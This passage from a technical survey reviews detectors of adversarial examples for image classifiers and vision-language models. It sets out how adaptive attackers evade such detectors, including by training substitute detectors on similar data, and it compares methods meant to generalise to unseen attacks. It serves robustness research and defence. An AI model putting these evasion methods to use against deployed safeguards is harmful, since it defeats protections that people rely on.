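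Feinman's detectors did better. People begin to notice the changes to a digit when the perturbation reaches a size of 3.81. On CIFAR-10, the dropout detector forced the attacker to use perturbations about five times as large, though they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

### Two detectors trained on disjoint halves

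Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half and trained a detector of Metzen's type on each half, so the two detectors shared no training data. The attacker knew the base classifier and the first detector but had no access to the second. On MNIST, 84% of the examples that evaded the first detector also evaded the second. When the attacker changed the digits 28% more, the figure rose to 98%.

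The second detector evidently shared most of the first one's blind spots, even though it trained on none of the same images. Those shared blind spots must come from something the two detectors had in common, such as the kind of data, the training attack, the base classifier or the detector's design, rather than from the particular images the first one trained on. Training detectors on disjoint datasets therefore doesn't make their failures independent.

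The 84% comes from one easy dataset and a base classifier that the attacker knew. But Carlini and Wagner obtained similar results when the attacker knew less. For the design by Grosse and colleagues, in which one network both classifies and detects, they trained a separate network on each half of the training data. Examples made on one network fooled the other 98% of the time, the same rate as for a pair of networks without detection, and the perturbations were only 4% larger. For Feinman's density detector on MNIST, an attacker with 5% of the training data succeeded against a defender who used the other 95%, without larger perturbations.

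Keeping the detector's weights and training images secret is weak protection, because an attacker who knows the general method can collect similar data, train a substitute detector and develop attacks against it.

### Re-evaluations since 2020

Designers responded by testing against adaptive attacks themselves. Almost none did so in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020, when Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. All thirteen turned out to be weaker than claimed. These are the results for two of the detection methods on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255:

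| Method | Measure | Original evaluation | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of how noise changes the classifier's outputs | Detection rate | 71.4% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained detectors beside a classifier | Robust accuracy | 30% | 11% |
| Adversarially trained detectors acting as the classifier | Robust accuracy | 55% | 37% |

Robust accuracy is the share of images that the system handles correctly under attack, measured here at a false-positive rate of 5%. The detectors in the last two rows kept some of their robustness, and Tramèr and colleagues thought a better attack was unlikely to lower those figures much further. Adaptive attacks don't always remove all of a detector's robustness, but a designer's own adaptive test can greatly overestimate it.

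Recent results are similar. The most detailed figures come from Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*. Their detector is a second classifier, the verifier, and the system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too little probability to the class that the base classifier chose. They divided the training data into four disjoint parts for different stages of the work and kept the official test set for the end. As in their tests of GraphRectify, every attack took the detector into account. The table gives the share of successful attacks on the classifier that also got past the detector, at a false-positive rate of about 5%:

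| Dataset | PGD (used in training) | APGD (unseen) | AutoAttack, then refined (unseen) | C&W-style, ℓ2 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 57.5% | 57.1% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 56.9% | 56.8% | 56.0% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 51.3% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

In the first three columns, the unseen attacks did no better than the familiar one, so there is no sign of over-specialisation to PGD. More than half of the attacks still got through. (The unseen attacks in those columns are close relatives of PGD, which makes this an easy test of generalisation.)

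Differences in attack strength could explain much of the pattern in the last column, though it looks like over-specialisation to ℓ∞ perturbations, at least on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. With ε = 8/255, an ℓ∞ perturbation of a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image has an ℓ2 size of at most 1.7, while the ℓ2 attack could go up to 3.0. STL-10 images are 96 by 96 pixels, so the same ℓ∞ limit allows an ℓ2 size of up to 5.2. The ℓ2 attack could therefore make larger perturbations than the others on the two datasets where it did best, but probably smaller ones on STL-10.

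The contrast is even starker in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026), which studies images altered so heavily that people can no longer recognise them, although the classifier still gives the original label. Borji set a Mahalanobis detector's threshold on clean images disjoint from those used to fit it. The detector flagged all of the altered images, but an adaptive attacker evaded it without making the attack any less successful.

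### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier it can be to detect adversarial examples than to classify them correctly. Detection is often assumed to be easier because a detector can reject an image without working out what it shows. A system with a detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every image within ε of x. Any such system can be turned into a classifier, possibly a very slow one, that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2 on at least as large a share of images.

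Given an input x̂, the classifier runs the original system and returns the system's label if the system accepts x̂. If the system rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and returns the system's label for that image. If there is none, the classifier guesses.

To see why this works, suppose the system is robust at ε on an image x, and an attacker moves x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. The search will always find an image that the system accepts, because the system accepts x itself, which lies within ε/2 of x̂. Any image x′ that the search finds is also within ε/2 of x̂, and therefore within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x. The system either rejects an image at that distance or labels it correctly, so it must have labeled x′ correctly, since it accepted it.

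Error-correcting codes work the same way. If we send every bit three times, as 000 or 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because turning one codeword into the other takes three flips. But it can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer codeword.

The search makes the classifier slow, because nobody knows an efficient way to search all the images around x̂ when the detector is a neural network. Tramèr also proved a converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε, although the detector may reject more clean images.

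### Using the theorem to check published claims

Researchers have studied robust classifiers for longer and more strictly than robust detectors, so the theorem lets us compare a new claim about detection with better-established results on classification. Tramèr converts a detector's published results into a robust accuracy by subtracting its false-positive rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error from 100%. For one detector on CIFAR-10, the claimed results gave 75% at ε = 2.9 in the ℓ2 norm. This implies a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at ε = 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%.

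Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art. They include several from earlier sections:

| Detector | Dataset and ε | Claimed robust accuracy with detection, at ε | Best classifier in 2021, at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST, ℓ2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
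| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |

Most of these papers measured average error on fixed attacks, and Tramèr's comparison treats the results as if they approximated the worst case. An implausible figure therefore suggests that the worst-case error is much higher than the measured one, but it doesn't refute the published measurement.

The theorem also does not strictly rule out such a detector, because a slow classifier might be more robust than a fast one. Tramèr doubts this, because adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images. Better robustness on new images therefore seems to require more data, but the slow classifier uses no more data than the detector did. Defences with proven robustness also fit the theorem well. On CIFAR-10, the best proven classifier had 39% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255,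 and the best proven detector had 37% at 8/255.

Passing the check is only weak evidence that a detector works. The noise-based detector that fell from 71.4% to 0% was one of the two whose claims looked plausible, because its implied robust accuracy was 66%, below the best classifier's 79%. For the verifier on CIFAR-10, the same subtraction gives roughly 30% at 8/255, which is also far below 79%, so the check gives no reason for suspicion.

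### Does evasion count as over-fitting?

Researchers disagree about whether a failure under adaptive attack counts as over-fitting. One view is that it does, because the designer developed the detector on known attacks and it failed on a new one. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data, and if the designers change the detector afterwards, the attack has to take the new version into account. Tramèr and colleagues likewise blame a "common misconception" that the peculiarities of examples from standard attacks are enough to detect all adversarial examples. A detector built on those peculiarities is over-specialised in the sense used here.

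On the other view, evasion is a separate failure from over-fitting and over-specialisation. Those are both gaps between two average errors, and a detector with neither gap can still be easy to evade. A system that fails on one permitted image in a trillion does equally well on training images, new images and any attack that picks perturbations without regard to where it fails. An attacker who can find those failures still beats it every time. Similarly, ordinary image classifiers do well on new photographs but remain vulnerable to adversarial examples.

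The second view seems more accurate, although many real detectors have both faults. The verifier let through 57% of the attacks from the family it had trained on, which is hard to call over-fitting to known attacks. The distinction also affects whether retraining helps. If a detector has over-specialised, training on the attack it missed should bring a lasting improvement, because that attack is fixed. An adaptive attacker searches again after the detector is retrained, and the new attacks may not resemble the examples the defender just added.

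### Detectors for attackers who are unaware of them

A detector that fails against attackers who know about it can still be useful if it takes little computation, because it can catch attackers who never learn that it exists. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a lightweight detector that checks for unusually large changes between consecutive layers of the base classifier. It needs only clean images for fitting, leaves the base classifier unchanged and can be added to one that has already had adversarial training. The paper compares it with an earlier method whose external model has almost 12 times as many parameters as the classifier it protects. Some detectors were not meant as defences. Ma and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that they intended theirs as a way to study adversarial examples.

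If the aim is only to catch attackers who don't know about the detector, average error on realistic attacks is the right measure, and the disjoint, unseen-attack and cross-architecture tests are the right tests. Detectors can work in this setting. The dropout detector, for example, caught 95% of C&W examples on CIFAR-10. But Carlini and Wagner found six detectors disappointing even against such attackers. Athalye and colleagues found that the detector by Ma and colleagues misses adversarial examples that the classifier labels with high confidence, even when the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

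The term "unaware" also excludes an attacker who knows the detector's design but not its weights. The experiment with disjoint halves shows how much such an attacker can do. Athalye and colleagues think that any convincing claim of security should at least assume that the attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm and can query the system. A designer who assumes less can still make a useful claim if the paper states the assumption next to the detection rate.

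## Training methods meant to limit over-fitting

A defender can retrain an over-specialised detector on an attack it missed, but only once that attack has appeared. Researchers have also tried to train detectors that miss fewer new attacks. Some vary the training attacks, some fit the detector to clean data only, and some use signals from a model other than the base classifier. The standard methods for limiting over-fitting are much older and mainly prevent memorisation.

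### Weight penalties and early stopping

A weight penalty adds λ‖ω‖² to the training loss, where ω contains the detector's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Memorising individual images tends to require large weights, so the penalty discourages it. Early stopping ends training when the score on separate validation data stops improving. It was the best remedy for robust overfitting, though that result comes from classifiers, not detectors.

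Neither a weight penalty nor early stopping steers training towards rules that work on new attacks. The hypothetical detector that looks for pixel differences of 8 after FGSM needs hardly any weights, so a penalty may even lead training to select it over a more complicated rule that also works at other attack strengths. Early stopping doesn't rule it out either, because it makes no mistakes on a validation set of new FGSM images.

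Early stopping can do more to limit over-fitting if the validation set contains an attack that the training set lacks. In *MetaAdvDet*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2019) trained on nine attacks, tested on five others and validated on one more, L-BFGS. They chose four passes through the data because the score on L-BFGS examples had levelled off by then. This method can catch over-specialisation, provided that the validation attack resembles those the detector will face later. How much it helps a detector is an open question.

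### A few examples of many attacks

*Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings* (Moayeri and Feizi, 2021) presents SimCat, a detector that needs very few adversarial examples. SimCat uses a frozen image encoder trained on ImageNet with SimCLR. This method needs no labels; it trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered views of the same photograph and different outputs for views of different photographs. SimCat then fits a logistic regression, with a weight penalty, on the encoder's 2,048 outputs.

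They attacked ImageNet photographs in eight ways, including PGD, C&W and methods that recolour or distort the image. Each photograph and its adversarial copy stayed on the same side of the split. They then compared detectors trained on one attack with detectors trained on seven, always testing on attacks absent from training:

| Training attacks | Adversarial training examples | Average accuracy on unseen attacks |
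|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 64.7% |
| Seven, 5 examples each | 35 | 66.5% |
| Seven, 20 examples each | 140 | 71.1% |

Detectors trained on 35 examples spread over seven attacks did better on average than detectors trained on 100 examples from a single attack. Most of this gain comes from avoiding a poor choice of training attack. The detector trained only on the JPEG-based attack scored 50.2% on the other attacks, and without it the single-attack detectors average 66.7%, slightly more than the detectors with 35 examples. The version with 140 examples has a clearer advantage, since it beat even the best single-attack detector, which averaged 69.2%.

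Training on a variety of attacks did not help with every new one. When C&W was left out of training, accuracy on it was 51.5% with five examples of each other attack and 51.1% with twenty. The C&W perturbations may have been fainter than the others. A detector trained on C&W alone averaged 62.2% on the other attacks, which fits the earlier pattern that training on weak attacks transfers to strong ones better than the reverse. The C&W images also came from a separate set of photographs, which could account for some of the difference.

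SimCat's accuracy on ImageNet was 79.2% even when it trained on 100 examples of each of the eight attacks used in the test. That is far too low for most uses, so over-specialisation is not its main problem on this dataset.

Moayeri and Feizi also tried an adaptive attack, which reduced the detector's robustness to 39%. Training on adaptive examples raised this to 72%. In each round, they fitted a detector to the original data plus the newest adaptive examples, then averaged its weights with those of the previous detector. Without the averaging, the final detector was less robust than one not trained on adaptive examples, probably because it had over-specialised to the latest batch.

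### Training for quick adaptation

MetaAdvDet is designed for a defender who will soon have a few labelled examples of a new attack. Training consists of many small tasks, each with clean images and images from one randomly chosen attack. For each task, a task network begins as a copy of a master network and takes 12 training steps on a few labelled examples. It then classifies other images from the same task. The gradients of the loss on those images, summed over 30 tasks, update the master network.

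The master network thus learns starting weights that adapt well after a little training. When a new attack appears, the defender copies these weights and trains for 20 steps on one or five examples of each class. Ma, Zhao and colleagues compared this with an ordinary network that got the same new examples. These are the F1 scores on the five unseen attacks:

| Dataset | Ordinary network, 1 example | MetaAdvDet, 1 example | Ordinary network, 5 examples | MetaAdvDet, 5 examples |
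|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.536 | 0.685 | 0.643 | 0.791 |
| MNIST | 0.797 | 0.987 | 0.808 | 0.993 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.744 | 0.848 | 0.850 | 0.944 |

The gains are large, but F1 here is computed with clean images as the positive class. If half the test images are clean, a detector that accepts every image has an F1 of 0.667, so 0.685 on CIFAR-10 is only slightly better. The method is considerably more useful with five examples.

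In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the two labels in every training task, so the network could not carry over a fixed rule for identifying adversarial images. This lowered F1 on CIFAR-10 from 0.686 to 0.616 with one new example, but only from 0.787 to 0.772 with five, so with five the detector evidently relied mostly on the new examples.

The method was also tested on adapting to another dataset and to attackers who target the detector, using a few labelled examples as in the cross-architecture benchmark. It can therefore shorten the time between the discovery of an attack and a working detector for it, but somebody has to notice the attack first.

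### Choosing and aligning source attacks

*AED-PADA* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a method for training a detector to work on new attacks without any examples of them. It first picks a small, varied set of training attacks, then trains the detector on features that those attacks share with a wider set.

They began with ten attacks, including FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and C&W, and trained an encoder to recognise which attack had produced an image. For image i, with encoder output zᵢ, the loss is

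Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log( exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ) )

The outer sum runs over P(i), the other images in the batch from the same attack, and the inner sum runs over all other images in the batch. The constant τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similar from dissimilar outputs. A low loss means that images from the same attack lie close together and far from images from other attacks.

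Next they grouped attacks whose features had similar distributions. For CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, this gave three groups. The first contained DeepFool and C&W, the second contained the basic iterative method and two versions of an attack on intermediate layers, and the third contained FGSM, PGD and three relatives. Taking one attack from each group gives 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 combinations. They scored each combination by dividing the spread of its attacks' features by how much the chosen attacks together differed from all ten. The best-scoring combination was C&W, the basic iterative method and DIM, a relative of FGSM that randomly resizes the image.

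These three attacks became the source domains, each with 5,000 clean and 5,000 adversarial images. The detector itself takes features from the image and from a copy passed through three fixed filters that keep only fine detail. Its training loss is

L = L_cls + λ L_d + γ L_disc

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the sources. The second, L_d, measures the distance between the average features of each source and those of an additional set of images, so minimising it brings these averages closer together. Each source has its own small classifier, and L_disc is the average disagreement between these classifiers on the additional set. Both λ and γ were 1.

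Standard domain adaptation would use unlabelled data from the target, here the unseen attack, as the further set. AED-PADA does not need such data. Peng and colleagues instead used a stand-in of 5,000 clean images and 500 images from each of the ten training attacks, so the method aligns three known attacks with ten known attacks. In terms of the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, this may reduce the difference between the sources and the stand-in, but it gives no guarantee for an attack unlike all ten.

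These are the accuracies on seven unseen attacks, with perturbations of at most 2 on the 0–255 scale:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | SVHN, ResNet-18 | SVHN, VGG16 | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 90.5% | 84.4% | 74.5% | 73.5% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| ILA-DA | 97.9% | 94.4% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Jitter | 97.1% | 93.3% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
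| SSA | 84.3% | 65.8% | 87.3% | 69.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| TI-FGSM | 97.7% | 93.1% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| VMI-FGSM | 97.8% | 93.4% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| VNI-FGSM | 97.7% | 93.5% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Average | 94.7% | 88.3% | 94.3% | 91.2% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

The averages are 2 to 10 points above those of the best rival detector trained on the same selected attacks. But the seven test attacks are only partly new. All of them stay within an ℓ∞ limit and use the classifier's gradients, so none relies only on the classifier's outputs. APGD is a version of PGD, ILA-DA builds on one of the training attacks, and three others are variations on FGSM.

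The SVHN results with ResNet-18 also contain a less obvious weakness. The detector has exactly the same accuracy, 99.730%, on five attacks, which suggests that in each case it caught all 10,000 attacked images and wrongly flagged 54 of the 10,000 clean ones. If the same clean images were used for every attack, its 74.5% accuracy on APGD means that it missed about half the attacked images. This is odd because APGD is closely related to PGD. One possible reason is that some attack programs return the original photograph when they fail, so many of the "missed" images may be clean.

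It is hard to tell which part of the method produces the gain. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, combinations with one attack from each group averaged 93.9%, and combinations from a single group averaged 92.2%. With VGG16, the difference was 0.4 points. Choosing attacks from different groups therefore helps a little, although even the single-group versions used all ten attacks through the stand-in. A plain network trained on all ten attacks, with labels and without alignment, would be a good control.

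Training on varied attacks did not help every detector. When Wang and colleagues' sentiment-style detector was trained on the selected attacks together instead of on one attack at a time, its average accuracy with ResNet-18 rose from 87.9% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 86.2% to 67.9% on ImageNet. The amount of training data also changed, so the variety of attacks may not have caused the drop on ImageNet.

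AED-PADA did well in several other tests. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained at a perturbation size of 2 scored 89.9% at size 1 and 95.2% at size 8. One trained on attacks against ResNet-18 scored 89.3% on attacks against VGG16, no worse than a detector trained on attacks against VGG16. Transfer between CIFAR-10 and SVHN reduced accuracy more, to 83.0% and 85.1%.

Some leakage remains because Peng and colleagues chose their alignment procedure from four candidates by comparing average scores on the seven test attacks. These averages differed by less than half a point, so the choice could have inflated the results only slightly.

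### Testing a batch against clean images

A detector that never trains on adversarial examples cannot over-specialise to a training attack. USAD, the batch test by Zhou and colleagues, checks whether a batch of incoming images comes from the same distribution as a reference set of clean images.

The test computes a number T(X, Y) that measures how much the sets X and Y differ. To estimate how large T gets by chance, it pools the images, divides them at random into two new sets of the original sizes, and computes T again. After many repetitions, it flags Y if the original T is above the 95th percentile of the shuffled values. If Y is clean and comes from the same distribution as X, the original division is equivalent to a random one, so the false-alarm rate is about 5%.

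Earlier tests of this kind compared the average features of the two sets. Zhou and colleagues found that adversarial batches often differ more in how widely their features spread. They measure the spread of the clean distribution P as

V(P) = E[ℓ(f(x), f(x))] − E[ℓ(f(x), f(x′))]

Here x and x′ are independent images from P, f gives the activations near the end of the base classifier, and ℓ is a Gaussian similarity that equals 1 for identical activations and approaches 0 for distant ones. The first term is therefore 1, so V(P) is 1 minus the average similarity of two different images. USAD's spread statistic compares this value for X and Y, and its other statistic measures the response to added noise.

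The method has to classify sets of images because a single image has no spread. Suppose a feature has mean 0 for both classes and a standard deviation of 1 for clean images and 2 for adversarial ones. A detector that flags single values beyond ±1.96 has a false-positive rate of 5% and detects only a third of the attacks. In batches of 50, the measured standard deviation is usually between about 0.8 and 1.2 for clean images and between about 1.6 and 2.4 for adversarial ones, so the batches are easy to tell apart.

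However, the test does not identify which images in a flagged batch are adversarial. Zhou and colleagues tested mixtures with as few as 20% adversarial images, whereas a batch of 50 with one adversarial image has 2%. At the earlier assumed rate of 1 in 10,000, most batches would have none, so the test suits sustained attacks much better than occasional ones.

USAD can still depend on its clean data. It tests whether two distributions differ, not whether an attack caused the difference, and Zhou and colleagues warn that harmless changes may also trigger it. A reference set of daytime photographs could cause USAD to flag every batch of night-time photographs. The two statistics also came from studying known attacks, so an attack that leaves the spread and the response to noise unchanged could go undetected.

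### Inconsistency between layers

The detector by Yun and colleagues, which looks for abrupt changes between layers, also uses only clean data, but it judges single images.

For its first score, they train small networks on clean images to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer. An attack that changes some layers more than others should make the reconstruction fail there. If e₁ to e_m are the squared errors at m layers, the score is

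RT = (log m − H(p)) · log((e₁ + … + e_m) / m)

Applying a softmax to the layers' errors gives p. Its entropy, H(p), is log m when all m layers have equal errors and 0 when one layer has all the weight, so large errors concentrated in a few layers give a high score.

The second score measures how much slight image transformations change the classifier's prediction relative to the activations. The transformations are trained to leave predictions on clean images stable. To combine the scores, the detector ranks each one against clean images, converts the ranks to values on a normal distribution, and adds the squares. Because the values are squared, a score far below the normal range also counts as suspicious.

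They used separate clean images for training, ranking and the threshold. They set the threshold on 5,000 images, targeting a false-positive rate of 5%, and the rate on another 5,000 was 5.58%.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, the combined detector had an ROC-AUC of 0.999 on FGSM, above 0.999 on AutoAttack and 0.960 on the Square attack. The ROC-AUC of LNG, an earlier detector built on a graph of reference examples, fell from 0.840 to 0.585 on AutoAttack when that attack was left out of its training. The combined detector avoids this loss because it is not trained on any attacks.

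The detector depends on clean data. After severe but harmless changes to the images, its old threshold flagged too many of them. Setting a new threshold on clean images with the same changes brought the false-positive rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%. A new base classifier also requires newly fitted reconstruction networks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far try to reduce the refitting needed for their own type of detector with GraphRectify.

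Known attacks can also influence such a detector indirectly. Yun and colleagues tested their central idea on FGSM, PGD, C&W and AutoAttack. They found abnormal growth at some layer in 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. The designers of any such detector must also choose which layers to use, and if they compare the options on PGD, they fit part of the detector to PGD.

Training a detector without adversarial examples does not stop an adaptive attacker. At a 5% false-positive rate, the system withstood only 21% to 23% of PGD attacks (ε = 8/255) designed to both lower the combined score and raise the classifier's loss.

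### Disagreement with a second model

FeatureLens and the CLIP-based detector get their signal from outside the base classifier but still train on attacks. Detectors based on prediction inconsistency can avoid training on attacks. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) explains the basic idea that an adversarial example may not fool every network, so disagreement between several models suggests that an input is adversarial.

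Ordinary mistakes also cause models to disagree. If two models each have 95% accuracy and make mistakes independently, exactly one of them is wrong on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of clean images. A rule that flags every disagreement would then have a false-positive rate of at least 9.5%. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the rate but also makes it more likely that one attack fools both.

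Argos is a detector that looks for a mismatch between an image and the label the classifier gives it. *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021) describes how Argos also flags clean images that the classifier gets wrong. A defender may welcome these alarms, since the label is wrong in these cases too.

BEYOND, a 2024 method, uses a separate self-supervised model to check whether an image is consistent with altered copies of itself. Without training on any adversarial examples, it reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.99 on CIFAR-10 for all five attacks in the comparison by Yun and colleagues. But against an adaptive attack at ε = 8/255, the protected system withstood only 13.8% of attempts when the detector's false-positive rate was 5%.

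### Sparse features in vision-language models

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, an attack detector for models that answer questions about images. SAEgis uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, then reconstructs the activations from those features. The autoencoder has 32,768 features, of which 64 can be active at a time. It trains on 500,000 ordinary samples and no attacks.

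Attacks come in at the next step. The researchers compared 800 clean images with 100 adversarial ones and kept the 256 features whose activity rose most under attack. SAEgis counts how many of these are active, on average, in each part of a new image. It flags the image if the count is above the 98th percentile for 100 separate clean images, for a target false-positive rate of 2%. (With so few images, the true rate could easily be 4% or 5% even on the same kind of data.)

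The tests of SAEgis covered the dataset and attack used in training, a different dataset, and a different attack. The main competing method compares an image's activations with the averages for clean and adversarial images. With signals from three layers, this method had an average F1 of 98.0% on familiar data, against 97.3% for SAEgis. On new datasets, its F1 fell to 82.2% while SAEgis reached 94.4%, so a test on familiar data alone would have favoured the detector that did worse on new datasets.

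The reported precision and recall also give the number of false alarms. These are the figures per 100 clean everyday images after fitting both detectors on medical images:

| Detector and test images | Fitted with SSA-CWA | Fitted with M-Attack | Fitted with FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, NIPS17 | 3 | 19 | 22 |
| Rival, NIPS17 | 20 | 77 | 78 |
| SAEgis, LLaVA | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| Rival, LLaVA | 25 | 95 | 96 |

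SAEgis did far better, but its false-positive rate was up to eleven times the target. Each row uses the same clean images, so the differences between columns come from the attack used to select the features, and setting a threshold on clean data does not remove that dependence.

In the cross-attack test, SAEgis selected its features using SSA-CWA, an older attack, and was tested on the other two attacks. With one layer near the language model, it caught 35% of M-Attack images from NIPS17, down from 95% when it had selected its features on M-Attack. With three layers, it caught 99%. The rival method recovered just as well with three layers, so the recovery came from combining layers rather than from the sparse features.

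The two target attacks activate nearly the same features in SAEgis, so they count as roughly one unseen attack. The researchers also used FOA-Attack to choose the layers and the number of features, which makes that attack only partly unseen.

### Tests of each method

The table lists the tests for each method, whether or not it did well. A blank means no known test.

| Method | New photographs | Unseen attacks | Different clean data | Different network | Adaptive attack |
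|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | On classifiers only | On classifiers only | | | |
| SimCat | Yes | Each of eight left out in turn | | | Yes |
| MetaAdvDet | Yes | Five, after 1 or 5 examples | After 1 or 5 examples | After 1 or 5 examples | After 1 or 5 examples |
| AED-PADA | Yes | Seven, mostly related to training attacks | Yes | Attacks made on another CNN | |
| USAD | Yes | Yes, no training attacks | | Attacks made on other networks | Yes |
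| Layer inconsistency | Yes | Yes, no training attacks | Yes, with and without a new threshold | Refitted for each network | Yes |
| BEYOND | Yes | Yes, no training attacks | | | Yes |
| SAEgis | Yes | Two, closely related | Yes | | |
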